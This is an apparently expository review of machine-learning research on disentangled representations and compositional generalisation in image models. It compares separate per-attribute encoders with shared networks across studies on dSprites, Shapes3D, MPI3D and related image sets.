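# Disentangled representations and generalisation to unseen attribute combinations: separate per-attribute encoders against shared networks

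## Attributes, encoders and the problem of unseen combinations

Compositional generalisation is the ability of a learning system to handle new combinations of familiar parts correctly. In image recognition the parts are usually attributes, such as the size, colour and shape of a small red cube. Researchers call an attribute that can change while the others stay the same a *factor of variation*. Neural networks often classify the combinations in their training data almost perfectly but fail on many new ones, even though each shape, size and colour appeared in training. One proposed remedy is to give each attribute its own network, so that the weights (the adjustable numbers inside a network) that recognise shape are separate from those that recognise colour. Since about 2020, experiments have tested whether this helps, how much, and what drawbacks it has.

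*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) describes the possible images as a grid with one axis per attribute. With *k* attributes of *n* values each, there are only *k* × *n* values to learn, but the grid has *n* to the power *k* cells, one for each combination. Shapes3D, a standard set of test images, has six attributes with a total of 57 values and 480,000 combinations. A training set drawn from the real world will leave most of such a grid empty.

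### What perfect training accuracy leaves open

Suppose a network has to name both the shape and the colour of an object, and the training pictures fill six cells out of nine:

| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cube** | missing | in training | in training |
| **Sphere** | in training | missing | in training |
| **Cone** | in training | in training | missing |

Each row and each column is missing one cell, so every shape and every colour still appears equally often. Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) choose their test cells the same way in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*.

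A network that gets every training picture right may have learned a rule for each attribute, using the outline to determine the shape and the hue to determine the colour. It may instead have memorised a list of six pairs ("green cube", "blue cube" and so on), in which case it matches each picture to the closest entry and outputs both halves of that entry. The rules and the list fit the training cells equally well. They also have the same *in-distribution accuracy*, which is accuracy on new images whose attribute combinations occurred in training, because a green cube in a new position still matches the "green cube" entry. Their results differ only on the red cube. The rules classify it correctly, but the list has no entry for it, and the nearest entries (green cube, blue cube, red sphere, red cone) each get one attribute wrong.

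The gaps also create a misleading correlation between colour and shape. No red object in the training pictures is a cube, so guessing the shape from the colour alone would be right half the time instead of a third. Training can use this correlation to lower the error, but it counts against the correct shape in exactly the pictures from the missing cells.

The solution a network learns therefore depends on its *inductive bias*, the preference for some solutions over others that its architecture and training method give it before it sees any data. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2021) tests this bias with two shapes and two colours. Only colour determines the label: green things are "dax" and purple things are "fep". In one condition, the learner trains on green and purple diamonds and is tested on a green circle.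 The other condition adds purple circles to the training set. The rule is unchanged, so a learner that relies only on colour calls the green circle a "dax" in both conditions. A learner that compares whole pictures with stored examples does worse with the extra data, because the green circle now resembles a "fep" in shape as much as a "dax" in colour. The drop in accuracy between the two conditions measures how much a learner relies on stored examples.

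Ordinary networks lost a good deal of accuracy when the irrelevant attribute appeared in training only with the opposite class. Dasgupta and colleagues trained a small recurrent network to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative, with the word "film" as the irrelevant attribute. On the held-out quarter of the grid, it scored 84% when no training review contained the word, and 30.1% when reviews of the opposite sentiment did. An image network that sorted photographs of celebrities by sex classified blond men correctly 75% of the time if its training set had no blond people, and 60% if it included blond women. In a simple two-dimensional task, neural networks lost more than a linear classifier, which lost nothing, but less than a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts from similarity to stored examples. Describing networks as memorised lists therefore exaggerates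 a real tendency.

Those networks predicted a single label. A network that predicts several attributes has the same problem with each one, because the other attributes are distractions, as colour is when the network is predicting shape.

### Encoders, heads and codes

The classifiers in these experiments have a large *encoder* and small *classifier heads*. The encoder $h$ turns the pixels of an image $x$ into a list of numbers $z = h(x)$, called the *representation* or *code*. The head for attribute $i$, often a single layer, turns the code into scores $g_i(z)$, one for each possible value of that attribute, and the value with the highest score is the network's answer. Uselis and colleagues restrict their heads to linear functions because a powerful enough head could memorise which code goes with which answer, and then any encoder that gave different images different codes would appear compositional.

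*Compositional generalisation* here means correct performance on combinations of attribute values that never occur together in training, although each value does occur there. Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, state the first condition formally: no combination has non-zero probability in both training and testing. If a value is absent from training, for example because no training picture is blue, the test is one of *extrapolation*. Separate encoders do not obviously help with extrapolation, because a colour head trained without blue examples gets no signal that would raise its score for "blue". Unseen combinations also vary in how much they overlap with the nearest training image, which Camposampiero and colleagues grade with an index, *c*.

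A natural guess is that a network will generalise to new combinations if its code represents the attributes separately. In a *disentangled representation*, each part of the code represents a different factor and is unaffected by the others. In an *entangled representation*, how one factor is represented depends on the values of others. For example, a number in the code might be high for green cubes and low for blue cubes. A head can still predict shape from such a code, but it has to learn how cubes are represented for each colour separately, and it has had no examples of red cubes. If the number that marks cubes were the same in every colour, what the head learned from green and blue cubes would also apply to red ones.

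Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, observed that no single formal definition of disentanglement was widely accepted. A survey by Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), *Disentangled Representation Learning*, sets out two definitions. Under the intuitive one, single numbers in the code respond to single factors and stay relatively unchanged when other factors vary. In Shapes3D, the number for object shape would change when a cube becomes a sphere and stay the same when the wall changes colour.

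The other definition comes from group theory. It starts from the transformations that change the scene, such as shifting the hue or swapping the shape, and supposes that they split into independent families, $G = G_1 \times G_2 \times \dots \times G_n$, one per factor. If $f$ maps the state $w$ of the scene to its code, the definition requires

$$f(g \cdot w) = g \cdot f(w)$$

for every transformation $g$. In words, changing the scene and then encoding it gives the same code as encoding the scene first and then applying a matching change to the code. The code must also split into parts $Z_1, \dots, Z_n$ such that only the transformations in $G_i$ affect $Z_i$. A part may have many dimensions here, and it need not line up with individual numbers in the code, a looseness that turns out to matter.

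Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, distinguish disentangling factors, which keeps them separate, from the older aim of learning *invariant* features, which are insensitive to whatever the task does not need. They recommend disentangling as many factors as possible while discarding as little information as is practical, because the same features may later be needed for several tasks. Separate encoders combine the two ideas, at least in principle. The shape encoder should be invariant to colour and the colour encoder to shape, while their codes together retain both attributes.

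### The three designs

In a *shared network*, also called monolithic, one encoder turns the picture into a single code, and every head takes that code as input. The heads are few and small compared with the encoder.

*Separate encoders* give each attribute its own complete network. Every network receives the whole image, and no two networks share weights. Madan and colleagues call this "Separate"; Camposampiero and colleagues call their version "explicitly disentangled", or ED. The drawback is that six attributes need six networks.

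*Partly shared encoders* share either their early or their late layers. Madan and colleagues built networks that begin as one trunk and split into a separate branch for each attribute after one, two or three blocks of layers. In the Attribute Invariant Networks (AINs) of Camposampiero and colleagues, each attribute starts with its own small encoder, and all attributes then use the same weights in one large network.

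What separates the designs in training is the route that error signals take. For each picture, every head has a *loss*, a number that is large when the head gives the correct value a low probability. Training works out the *gradient* of the loss, meaning how much the loss would rise or fall if each weight changed slightly, and then nudges every weight in the direction that lowers it. The calculation runs backwards from the head into the encoder that feeds it. If $\theta$ stands for the weights of a shared encoder, then

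$$\nabla_\theta L = \nabla_\theta L_{\text{shape}} + \nabla_\theta L_{\text{colour}} + \nabla_\theta L_{\text{size}}$$

and each step is a compromise between all the attributes. A feature that responds to green cubes as a unit can lower the shape loss and the colour loss at once, so a shared encoder may well acquire it. With separate encoders the gradient of the colour loss with respect to the shape encoder's weights is exactly zero, and colour labels play no part in shaping that encoder. In an AIN the private early weights receive gradients from one attribute's loss and the large common network receives them from all.

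There is also a reasonable argument for sharing, since edges and outlines are useful for more than one attribute. Madan and colleagues recount that many designers of vision systems had come to share layers between object recognition and viewpoint estimation because they thought each task could benefit from the other. On that view, separate encoders are redundant because they learn the same edges several times.

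### Separate codes and separate weights

Separation can thus be a goal for the code or a property of the weights. The usual way to separate the code is through the training objective. The network keeps one encoder, and an extra penalty pushes the numbers in its code towards independence. All the methods that Locatello and colleagues compared work this way. Separate encoders instead build separation into the architecture. Achieving either kind of separation does not guarantee the other.

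With separate weights, the shape encoder still receives the whole picture, including colour. It isn't trained on colour labels, but using colour lowers its loss whenever colour helps to predict shape, as it does in a grid with missing cells. Camposampiero and colleagues therefore say that ED networks and AINs promote independence among attributes but do not guarantee that it is complete.

Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, studied the same gap between structure and function in a toy network of two 25-neuron modules, each given its own picture of a handwritten digit. To solve the task, a module had to recognise its own digit but needed to know only whether the other digit was odd or even. Béna and Goodman varied the proportion of possible connections between the modules that existed. Networks with a modularity above 0.4, on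 a standard scale whose maximum for this set-up is 0.5, still specialised only weakly. By the formula they use, a modularity of 0.4 means that only about one in nine of the possible connections exists. Specialisation rose sharply only when the modules were almost completely separate.

Separate encoders are at that extreme because they have no connections between them, so this result should not count against them. Two other results from the same study are more relevant. Specialisation was much lower when both modules received the same input, as separate encoders do. It did not appear when the two digits were strongly correlated, because one digit then carried much information about the other. Missing cells also correlate attributes, though usually more weakly.

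Conversely, a network that shares all its weights can still have a well-separated code. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained recurrent networks on 11 cognitive tasks and chose two with no computation in common. One was to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and the other was to report which of two stimuli was stronger. They then looked for a *double dissociation*, in which removing one piece of the network harms only one task and removing another piece harms only the other. In networks with the smooth activation function tanh, most neurons contributed to both tasks, and removing neurons gave a dissociation score of 0.00. When they instead searched for directions in the network's activity, each a weighted mixture of many neurons, and removed those, the score rose to 0.37 if the directions had to be at right angles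 and to 0.47 if they did not.

This separation is partial, but it occurred despite the shared weights. Networks with a different activation function, softplus, reached 0.73, and Saha and colleagues needed task labels to find the right directions. They also found separable directions for a picture's content and artistic style in image networks pretrained on other data, carried by overlapping sets of neurons. Such codes count as entangled under the intuitive definition, which requires a single number for each factor. The group-theoretic definition is less strict, because its parts can lie at any angle to the neurons. An experiment in which shared networks fail on new combinations therefore does not by itself show that their codes are entangled, nor does the success of separate encoders show how cleanly their codes separate the factors.

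### The image sets

To hold out a combination, an experimenter needs pictures whose attributes are all known. Much of the evidence comes from six image sets with this property. Camposampiero and colleagues use all six, including the photographed version of MPI3D, which also has two rendered versions. The other five sets are computer-drawn.

| Image set | What the pictures show | Attributes (number of values) | Combinations |
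|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Drawn: a flat white square, ellipse or heart | shape (3), scale (6), orientation (40), horizontal position (32), vertical position (32) | 737,280 |
| Shapes3D | Drawn: a solid in a simple room | floor colour (10), wall colour (10), object colour (10), scale (8), shape (4), orientation (15) | 480,000 |
| MPI3D | Photographed: an object on a robot arm | object colour (6), shape (6), size (2), camera height (3), background colour (3), two arm angles (40 each) | 1,036,800 |
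| I-RAVEN | Drawn: black-and-white figures from a visual puzzle | shape (5), size (6), colour (10), angle (8) | 2,400 |
| Cars3D | Drawn: computer models of cars | car type (183), orientation (24), elevation (4) | 17,568 |
| CLEVR | Drawn: solids in detailed renderings | shape (3), size (3), material (2), colour (8) | 144 |

dSprites (Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, 2017, *dSprites*) and Shapes3D (Burgess and Kim, 2018, *3D Shapes Dataset*) contain every combination of attribute values exactly once. Camposampiero and colleagues list the values for I-RAVEN and CLEVR, and multiplying the number of values for each attribute gives the totals. They also list a "height" attribute with three values for Cars3D, which the table omits because type, orientation and elevation already account for all 17,568 images.

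The classifiers do not have to predict every attribute in the table. Camposampiero and colleagues leave out orientation in dSprites and angle in I-RAVEN because they are ambiguous (a square looks the same after a quarter turn). They also leave out orientation in Shapes3D, and size in MPI3D, where holding out one of only two values would remove too many pictures. That leaves six attributes to predict for MPI3D, five for Shapes3D, four each for dSprites and CLEVR, and three each for I-RAVEN and Cars3D. Because the omitted attributes still vary, each predicted combination appears in several different pictures (40 in dSprites), so in-distribution accuracy can be measured on images the network has not seen before.

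Even the photographs differ greatly from everyday ones. Gondal, Wuthrich and colleagues (2019), in *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World*, took them inside a closed rig hung with black sheets, using three fixed cameras and a robot arm that moved 3D-printed objects through 40 positions on each of two joints. To test how well findings on computer-generated images carry over to photographs, they also rendered the whole set twice, once crudely and once so realistically that the renderings are hard to tell from the photographs. They trained 270 autoencoders, networks that compress a picture into a code and rebuild it from that code. Codes learned on renderings worked rather poorly on photographs. The choice of method transferred better, since the method and settings that did best on the crude renderings beat a randomly chosen alternative on the photographs 78% of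 the time. If classifiers behave similarly, a ranking of designs on computer-generated images is more trustworthy than the accuracy figures.

### Exact-match accuracy

Most of the scores for these image sets are *exact-match accuracy*, the share of images for which the network predicts every attribute correctly. It is a strict measure. If a network predicts four attributes, each with 90% accuracy and independent errors, its exact-match accuracy is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. To reach 90% exact-match accuracy, it would need about 97.4% accuracy on each attribute.

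The score also depends on the number of attributes. An accuracy of 90% per attribute gives a score of 73% with the three attributes of Cars3D and 53% with the six of MPI3D, so a lower score on MPI3D need not mean that the network recognises any single attribute less well. It is therefore safer to compare designs on the same image set than across sets.

Errors on different attributes may not be independent. With four attributes at 90% accuracy each, exact-match accuracy could be as high as 90%, if all the errors fell on the same pictures, or as low as 60%, if no two errors fell on the same picture. Unseen combinations can push accuracy towards the lower figure. In the nine-cell grid example, the network with the memorised list labels a red cube "green cube" or "red sphere", so half of its individual answers are correct but its exact-match accuracy is zero.

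## Autoencoders trained to disentangle, tested on combinations they never saw

One way to test whether separation helps is to separate only the code and keep the weights shared. The best-known experiments to do this used autoencoders that were also trained to disentangle their codes. Some of the codes scored close to perfect on a standard measure of disentanglement, but the networks still failed on many unseen combinations.

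### The β-VAE

An ordinary autoencoder turns each picture into a single code. The encoder of a *variational autoencoder* (VAE) instead gives a mean and a variance for every number in the code. Together these define a small cloud of codes, $q(z \mid x)$, for the picture $x$. Training draws a code $z$ at random from the cloud, and the decoder rebuilds the picture from it. The β-VAE, which Higgins and colleagues introduced in 2017, minimises

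$$L(x) = -\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\big[\log p(x \mid z)\big] + \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid x) \,\|\, p(z)\big)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, which is small when the decoder gives the original picture a high probability. The second measures how far the cloud is from a fixed distribution $p(z)$, the *prior*, in which all the numbers are independent. Setting β to 1 gives the ordinary VAE, and a higher β gives this second term more weight.

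The link between this penalty and disentanglement is clearer when the penalty is averaged over all pictures, because it then splits in two:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(z \mid x) \,\|\, p(z))\big] = I(x; z) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z) \,\|\, p(z)\big)$$

$q(z)$ is the distribution of codes over the whole image set. Matching the prior requires the numbers in the code to be independent, so the last term pushes them towards independence. But a high β also reduces $I(x; z)$, the information the code carries about the image, and this worsens the reconstructions. The FactorVAE variant keeps the ordinary VAE loss and adds a penalty on the *total correlation* of the code, which is zero exactly when its numbers are independent.

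### Why pictures alone do not identify the factors

The numbers in a code can be independent without corresponding to the factors that generated the pictures. Suppose that size and hue, on suitable scales, follow independent standard normal distributions. A plot of one against the other is a round cloud, which looks the same after a 45-degree rotation. The rotated axes measure (size + hue)/√2 and (size − hue)/√2, which are also independent and normally distributed. A decoder that first reverses the rotation produces the same pictures with the same frequencies. The pictures therefore give no basis for choosing between the two codes, although a change of size alters both numbers in the rotated code.

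Locatello and colleagues proved that the problem is not special to normal distributions. For any two or more independent factors with a probability density, there are infinitely many one-to-one functions $f$ that leave the distribution of the factors unchanged and yet have

$$\frac{\partial f_i(u)}{\partial u_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{almost everywhere, for all } i \text{ and } j$$

so that every number in the new code depends on every factor. A method that receives only pictures cannot tell which of the two codes is the disentangled one. The theorem does not say that such methods always fail. It says that success depends on assumptions built into the model and on whether the data happen to fit them.

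In practice, these methods did not disentangle attributes reliably. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, covering six methods, six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds on each of seven image sets. The seed and the penalty strength seemed to matter more than the method, and they found no way to identify the well-disentangled models without labels. The penalties did make the randomly drawn codes uncorrelated. But researchers normally represent an image by the mean of the distribution its code is drawn from, and for all but one of the methods examined, those means generally became more correlated as the penalty grew.

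### Scoring disentanglement

The experiments below mostly use a score that Eastwood and Williams proposed in 2018, known as DCI disentanglement. It starts with a regression for each factor, which predicts the factor's value from the code. Let $C_{ij}$ be the size of the coefficient that number $i$ of the code has in predicting factor $j$, and let $P_{ij}$ be that coefficient as a share of all the coefficients of number $i$. With $J$ factors, number $i$ scores

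$$d_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{J} P_{ij} \log_J P_{ij}$$

A number that helps predict only one factor scores 1, and one that helps equally with every factor scores 0. With five factors, a number that helps equally with only two scores about 0.57. The overall score averages these scores, giving more weight to numbers with larger coefficients.

Other scores exist, and they do not always agree. Locatello and colleagues compared six. All except *modularity*, which measures whether each number depends on at most one factor, correlated strongly on dSprites and two of its variants, but only mildly on the other image sets. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, also reports systematic differences between the scores. A result that relies on DCI alone might look different under another measure.

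### Gaps of different sizes

*Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) uses probabilities to argue that disentangled codes should help with unseen combinations. Suppose that $x$ is a shape and $y$ a colour, and that both occur in training but never together. A model that has learned the joint distribution gives the pair a probability near zero, whereas one that has learned the distributions of shape and colour separately gives it $q(x)\,q(y)$, which is above zero.

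Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, tested this expectation on dSprites and Shapes3D. They trained ordinary VAEs, β-VAEs with β at 8 and 12, and FactorVAEs with three penalty strengths, and asked them to rebuild pictures from three kinds of gap in the training data:

| Gap | What training lacks | Example in dSprites | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
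| Recombination-to-element | one combination of values of all the factors | small ellipses in the bottom right corner, at a third of the rotations | all models succeeded |
| Recombination-to-range | every picture that combines certain values of some of the factors | squares in the right half | all models failed |
| Extrapolation | every picture with certain values of one factor | any shape in the right half | all models failed |

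The models varied widely in how disentangled they were, but this made no difference to which gaps in the training data they could fill. Even a decoder given the true factor values instead of a learned code failed on the two larger gaps. On the smallest gap, the more entangled models tended to reconstruct the images slightly better, because models with a high β lost detail. At β = 12, for example, small ellipses often came out as circles.

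Disentanglement did change the kind of error. For a square in the right half of the picture, entangled models tended to produce a blob in the correct place. The more disentangled models produced a clean but wrong shape in the correct place, usually the most similar shape from the training pictures at that position.

Montero and colleagues concluded that all the models generalise by overall similarity to the training pictures. The occasional successes in Shapes3D fit this account. Training included no oblong objects in the colours from cyan to magenta, and the models did better on cyan oblongs than on magenta ones. Cyan is close to green, a colour in which oblongs did occur. But the gaps in the table differ in both size and kind. The missing ellipses are one block out of 243, the missing squares are a sixth of all dSprites pictures, and the extrapolation gap removes half. From this study alone,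 it is hard to tell whether the models failed because of the kind of combination or because so much was missing.

Rebuilding a picture may also give a network little reason to learn how factors combine. Montero and colleagues therefore designed a composition task, in which the network receives two pictures and an instruction such as "shape", and has to output the first picture with the shape of the second. The results followed the same pattern. With a recombination-to-range gap, the error was 50 on training examples and 346 on test examples, while with the smallest gap it was 37 in training and 14 in the test.

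### Encoder or decoder

An autoencoder can reconstruct an unfamiliar picture badly because the encoder gives it the wrong code, or because the decoder turns a correct code into the wrong picture. Only the first error matters for a classifier, which has no decoder. In *Lost in Latent Space*, Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022) set out to distinguish the two errors.

They needed codes that were disentangled enough to show where each picture ought to land, so they used the composition task again. The network combines the codes $z_1$ and $z_2$ of the two pictures as

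$$z_{\text{out}} = z_1 \odot (1 - c) + z_2 \odot c$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the codes number by number and $c$ depends on the instruction. If $c$ is 1 for one number and 0 for the rest, only that number comes from the second picture. The result is correct only if that number carries the whole of the requested factor and nothing else, which is a strong pressure to disentangle. Typical models scored above 0.95.

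The encoders also failed on unseen combinations. They mapped the combinations that occurred in training to a regular lattice, with one cluster for each pair of values, but they did not map the missing combinations to the empty places in that lattice. In dSprites and Shapes3D, the codes for missing combinations shifted so far that they overlapped with the clusters of familiar ones. In MPI3D, they were more scattered and shifted less.

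Two further tests showed that the encoder failed even when it did not have to learn alongside a decoder. In one, Montero and colleagues removed the decoder and trained the encoder to output the true factor values. In the other, they trained a complete model on all the pictures, froze its decoder, and then retrained the encoder without the held-out combinations. In both cases the encoder misplaced the combinations missing from its training data.

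### Factors that share pixels

Some pairs of factors were easier. All the failures so far involved an object's shape together with its position or colour. These factors jointly determine the same pixels, and Montero and colleagues call such pairs *interactive*. The floor and wall colours in Shapes3D determine different pixels, so a network can learn each from its own part of the picture. The table gives errors for Wasserstein autoencoders, a relative of the VAE that compares only the overall distribution of codes with the prior. Montero and colleagues trained two versions for each gap, and the table reports the one with the higher disentanglement score.

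| Image set | Missing combination | Same pixels? | Disentanglement | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | square, right half | yes | 0.98 | 2.0 | 45.1 |
| Shapes3D | pill, blue or purple | yes | 1.00 | 5.9 | 214.4 |
| MPI3D | cylinder, half the range of one arm angle | yes | 0.98 | 1.6 | 5.2 |
| Shapes3D | warm floor, cold wall | no | 0.97 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| MPI3D | cylinder or sphere, salmon background | no | 0.97 | 1.7 | 2.5 |

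The pill colours are the clearest case. The code had a practically perfect score, and the test error was 36 times the training error. With floor and wall colours, the score was slightly lower and the error rose by only a quarter. (The other version did worse there, with a test error of 32.9, but that was still far below its 224.2 on the pills.)

The amount of missing data cannot fully explain these results. In MPI3D, the models could fill a gap of about a sixth of the pictures but could not rebuild the missing cylinders, which were only about an eighth. These fractions are based on the number of values each factor has.

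Shared pixels don't fully explain the failures either. In a simpler test, the pictures contained only a circle, and the two factors were its horizontal and vertical position. Both factors affect the same pixels, yet a model could rebuild circles in the middle of the picture after training without any there. It failed when the missing circles were in a corner. The middle has training positions on every side, so the model could interpolate. A model of the same design also failed when the pictures contained triangles and squares and only the triangles were missing from the middle during training. Similarity to the training pictures and the way the factors combine both seem to matter.

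Changing the form of the code did not solve the interactive cases. CascadeVAE uses separate discrete numbers for factors such as shape, but it could not place a familiar shape in a new position. A VAE based on group theory handled the missing floor-and-wall combinations in Shapes3D but failed on those involving pills. Montero and colleagues suggest that networks learn to associate pictures with factor values without learning how the factors jointly produce a picture. Their explanation fits the results, but they did not test it directly.

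### The same splits with and without labels

An autoencoder has to discover the factors without labels, which might put it at a disadvantage. In *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) trained more than 2,000 models to compare 17 approaches on the same splits. The β-VAE was unsupervised, and three other disentangling methods had weak supervision, such as related pairs of pictures. For these four, a small network then learned to predict the factors from the frozen code. The fully supervised approaches, which included several standard image networks, predicted all the factors directly from the picture. A last group started from networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

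The image sets were dSprites, Shapes3D, the photographed version of MPI3D, and CelebGlow, a new set of generated celebrity faces with factors such as age, hair colour and smiling. About 30% of the pictures were for training and 70% for testing. In the composition split, training lacked one corner of the grid of combinations. Interpolation left out values in between, extrapolation left out values above a threshold, and a random split served as the baseline. For each factor $i$ the score was

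$$R_i^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{MSE}_i}{\sigma_i^2}$$

where $\mathrm{MSE}_i$ is the mean squared error and $\sigma_i^2$ the variance of the factor. A perfect prediction scores 1, and always guessing the mean scores 0.

Performance generally fell on the systematic splits, whatever the supervision or architecture, and it fell most on the photographs. The fully supervised networks did better on these splits than the disentangling methods, so labels helped somewhat. No approach generalised well on all the splits.

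Shapes3D and CelebGlow were exceptions. Composition and interpolation largely succeeded on Shapes3D, and performance dropped only slightly on CelebGlow. The Shapes3D result is compatible with the failures on coloured pills, because Schott and colleagues did not split along shape, which has no natural order. Their Shapes3D test therefore did not include the combinations that Montero and colleagues had found hard. Their explanation, which resembles the one in *Lost in Latent Space*, is that the floor, wall and object are nearly always in the same place, so a network can read each colour from a fixed spot. In MPI3D, it first has to find the tip of the robot arm.

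Another result favours shared networks. When a single factor took a value outside the training range, the networks still predicted the other factors with close to their usual accuracy despite sharing weights, though these predictions varied much more. Most of the error was in the unfamiliar factor, for which the networks tended to predict values closer to the training mean.

Schott and colleagues' results on disentanglement seem to contradict those of Montero and colleagues. Among the four disentangling methods, higher DCI scores went with better predictions (a correlation of 0.63, or 0.67 by rank), although the strength of the correlation varied between image sets and splits. Much of the difference may come from how the two groups measured disentanglement. In their 2021 study, Montero and colleagues computed the score from training pictures, so it could be high even if the encoder misplaced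 every unseen combination. Schott and colleagues included test pictures, so the same mistakes would lower the score. They also found that an artificial code that was perfectly disentangled on the test pictures gave an $R^2$ of at least 0.99. Together, the studies suggest that a code helps if it stays disentangled on new combinations, and that a good score on familiar combinations doesn't guarantee that it will.

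### Codes divided by object

*Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (Montero, Bowers and Malhotra, 2024) tested Slot Attention, an *object-centric* method, on the same coloured pills. Its code consists of several vectors, or slots, which compete for parts of the image. The decoder rebuilds the contents of each slot separately and then combines them. On the pills missing from training, its error was 9.8, against 180.3 for a Wasserstein autoencoder. Errors below about 20 are usually invisible in these pictures. Some autoencoders can therefore handle a pair of factors that share pixels, and the earlier failures had something to do with how those models represented the scene.

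Combining shape with rotation remained difficult. When the training data lacked half the rotations of the heart in dSprites, Slot Attention seemed to identify the right shape and angle but drew the heart badly. This is probably because the small dip in the heart looks different at each angle, so a new rotation also contains a new local detail. To test this, Montero and colleagues made images of pentominoes, shapes made of five squares, whose outlines have only straight lines and right angles. They withheld half the rotations for four of the twelve shapes. A simplified model with a single slot rebuilt the missing rotations well, with an error of 2.2 against 10.6 for the Wasserstein autoencoder. It could also rebuild three shapes entirely absent from training.

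Even when reconstructions were good, however, attributes were hard to recognise in missing combinations. A classifier that read the shape from the single-slot code was right 97.7% of the time on familiar combinations and 49.9% on missing ones. The Wasserstein autoencoder did worse on both (49.0% and 25.8%), and accuracy fell by about half in both models. Classification is the relevant test for the comparison with separate encoders. Montero and colleagues ran each of these tests with only one random seed, because preliminary runs showed little variation.

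Kapl, Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, moved to richer scenes with three to six textured objects. A network had to answer questions about pictures whose objects had unseen combinations of properties. It received either the *dense* code of DINOv2, a large pretrained image network, or an object-centric code learned from it. The dense code describes 256 patches of the image, whereas the object-centric one has only seven slots. The training sets always had 40,000 images but differed in how many of the possible objects they contained. On CLEVRTex, a textured version of CLEVR, the percentages of correct answers were:

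| Share of possible objects in training | Dense, small answering network | Object-centric, small | Dense, larger answering network | Object-centric, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 69.5 | 76.5 | 85.4 | 82.5 |
| 40% | 58.8 | 71.1 | 70.3 | 73.3 |
| 20% | 50.0 | 55.6 | 55.4 | 55.5 |

The object-centric code was clearly better with a small answering network, but most of its advantage disappeared with a larger one, and the dense code did better when training was most varied. The advantage was largest on CLEVRTex and at most 1.6 points on the two other image sets.

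Variety in the training images made a larger difference than the choice of code. With the larger answering network, the dense code lost 30 points when the share of possible objects included in training fell from 80% to 20%, although the number of images stayed the same. Even a network that received the true properties of every object dropped from almost 100% to below 80%. Kapl and colleagues found that training on about 16,000 images from the most varied set nearly always worked as well as training on 40,000 from the next most varied.

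Because slots separate objects from one another rather than an object's shape from its colour, these results support dividing the code but not disentangling attributes in particular.

### Evidence in favour of disentangled codes

Disentangled codes have benefits, but many of the favourable results are not about unseen combinations. In 2019 van Steenkiste and colleagues tested the codes on abstract visual reasoning puzzles, in which a network picks the picture that completes a pattern, and found that they let networks learn from fewer examples. Montero and colleagues, reviewing this work in 2021, describe the gain as mainly in sample efficiency rather than generalisation. Locatello and colleagues found no such gain in their tests, so it may depend on the task.

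Some earlier studies did report success on new combinations. Esmaeili and colleagues (2019) trained a model that reconstructed handwritten digits in styles missing from training, such as a thick 7, and attributed this partly to its disentangled code. Montero and colleagues point out that the study did not vary the degree of disentanglement, so an entangled model might have done as well. Bowers and colleagues (2016) provide better evidence. Their memory network could recall lists containing new words only when it had learned units that responded selectively to single letters.

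*Right for the Right Latent Factors* (2022) gives a more direct example from images. In its training images, particular shapes appeared with particular colours, and the test images paired them differently. Ordinary generative models mostly reconstructed the colour correctly but often gave the object the shape that had appeared with that colour in training. A model also trained to disentangle the two factors reconstructed the new combinations better. This is some evidence that the right kind of training can help even when factors share pixels, though the comparison rests largely on example reconstructions.

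Uselis and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Abbasi and colleagues of CLIP models, which are large networks that learn to match images with captions. Models with more disentangled codes recognised unusual pairs of objects and attributes more accurately. This is a correlation, and the models may also differ in other ways that affect both disentanglement and accuracy. To measure disentanglement, Abbasi and colleagues assumed that a code is roughly a sum of parts for the individual words, but Uselis and colleagues doubt that this always holds.

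Another objection is that the negative studies tested too narrow a kind of code. *Vector-based Representation is the Key* (2023) notes that the work of Montero's group and a similar study by Xu and colleagues tested only VAEs that represent each factor with a single number, and argues for using a vector for each factor instead. The group-theoretic definition of disentanglement allows vectors, but the DCI metric, which scores numbers one at a time, is not designed to reward them. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) still calls the relationship between disentanglement and compositional generalisation unclear, and Uselis and colleagues describe the evidence as often mixed or limited.

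### One encoder for every attribute

In all these image experiments, the attributes shared an encoder, whereas the ED models of Camposampiero and colleagues give shape and colour separate networks. The β-VAE and its relatives changed the loss, and Slot Attention divided the code by object. Schott and colleagues trained networks on labels for each factor, and Montero and colleagues trained encoders on the true factor values, but both used one set of weights to predict all the factors.

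The results therefore don't show whether separating the weights would help. The question is more pressing because *Lost in Latent Space* traced much of the failure to the encoder, the part that separate networks would replace. But a shape encoder with its own weights would still have to recognise a blue pill after training on pills in other colours.

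## Two separate networks against one shared network: object category and viewpoint

Classifiers offer a more direct test than autoencoders of whether an encoder generalises better to new combinations when it doesn't share its weights. Madan and colleagues trained networks to identify an object's category and the viewpoint of the picture, using either one network for both tasks or a separate network for each. For example, the training pictures might show a Ford Thunderbird only from the front and a Mitsubishi Lancer only from the side. The test would then be to identify both the model and the viewpoint in a picture of a Thunderbird from the side. Separate networks did far better than a shared one on unseen combinations, while the shared network did as well or slightly better on new pictures of familiar combinations.

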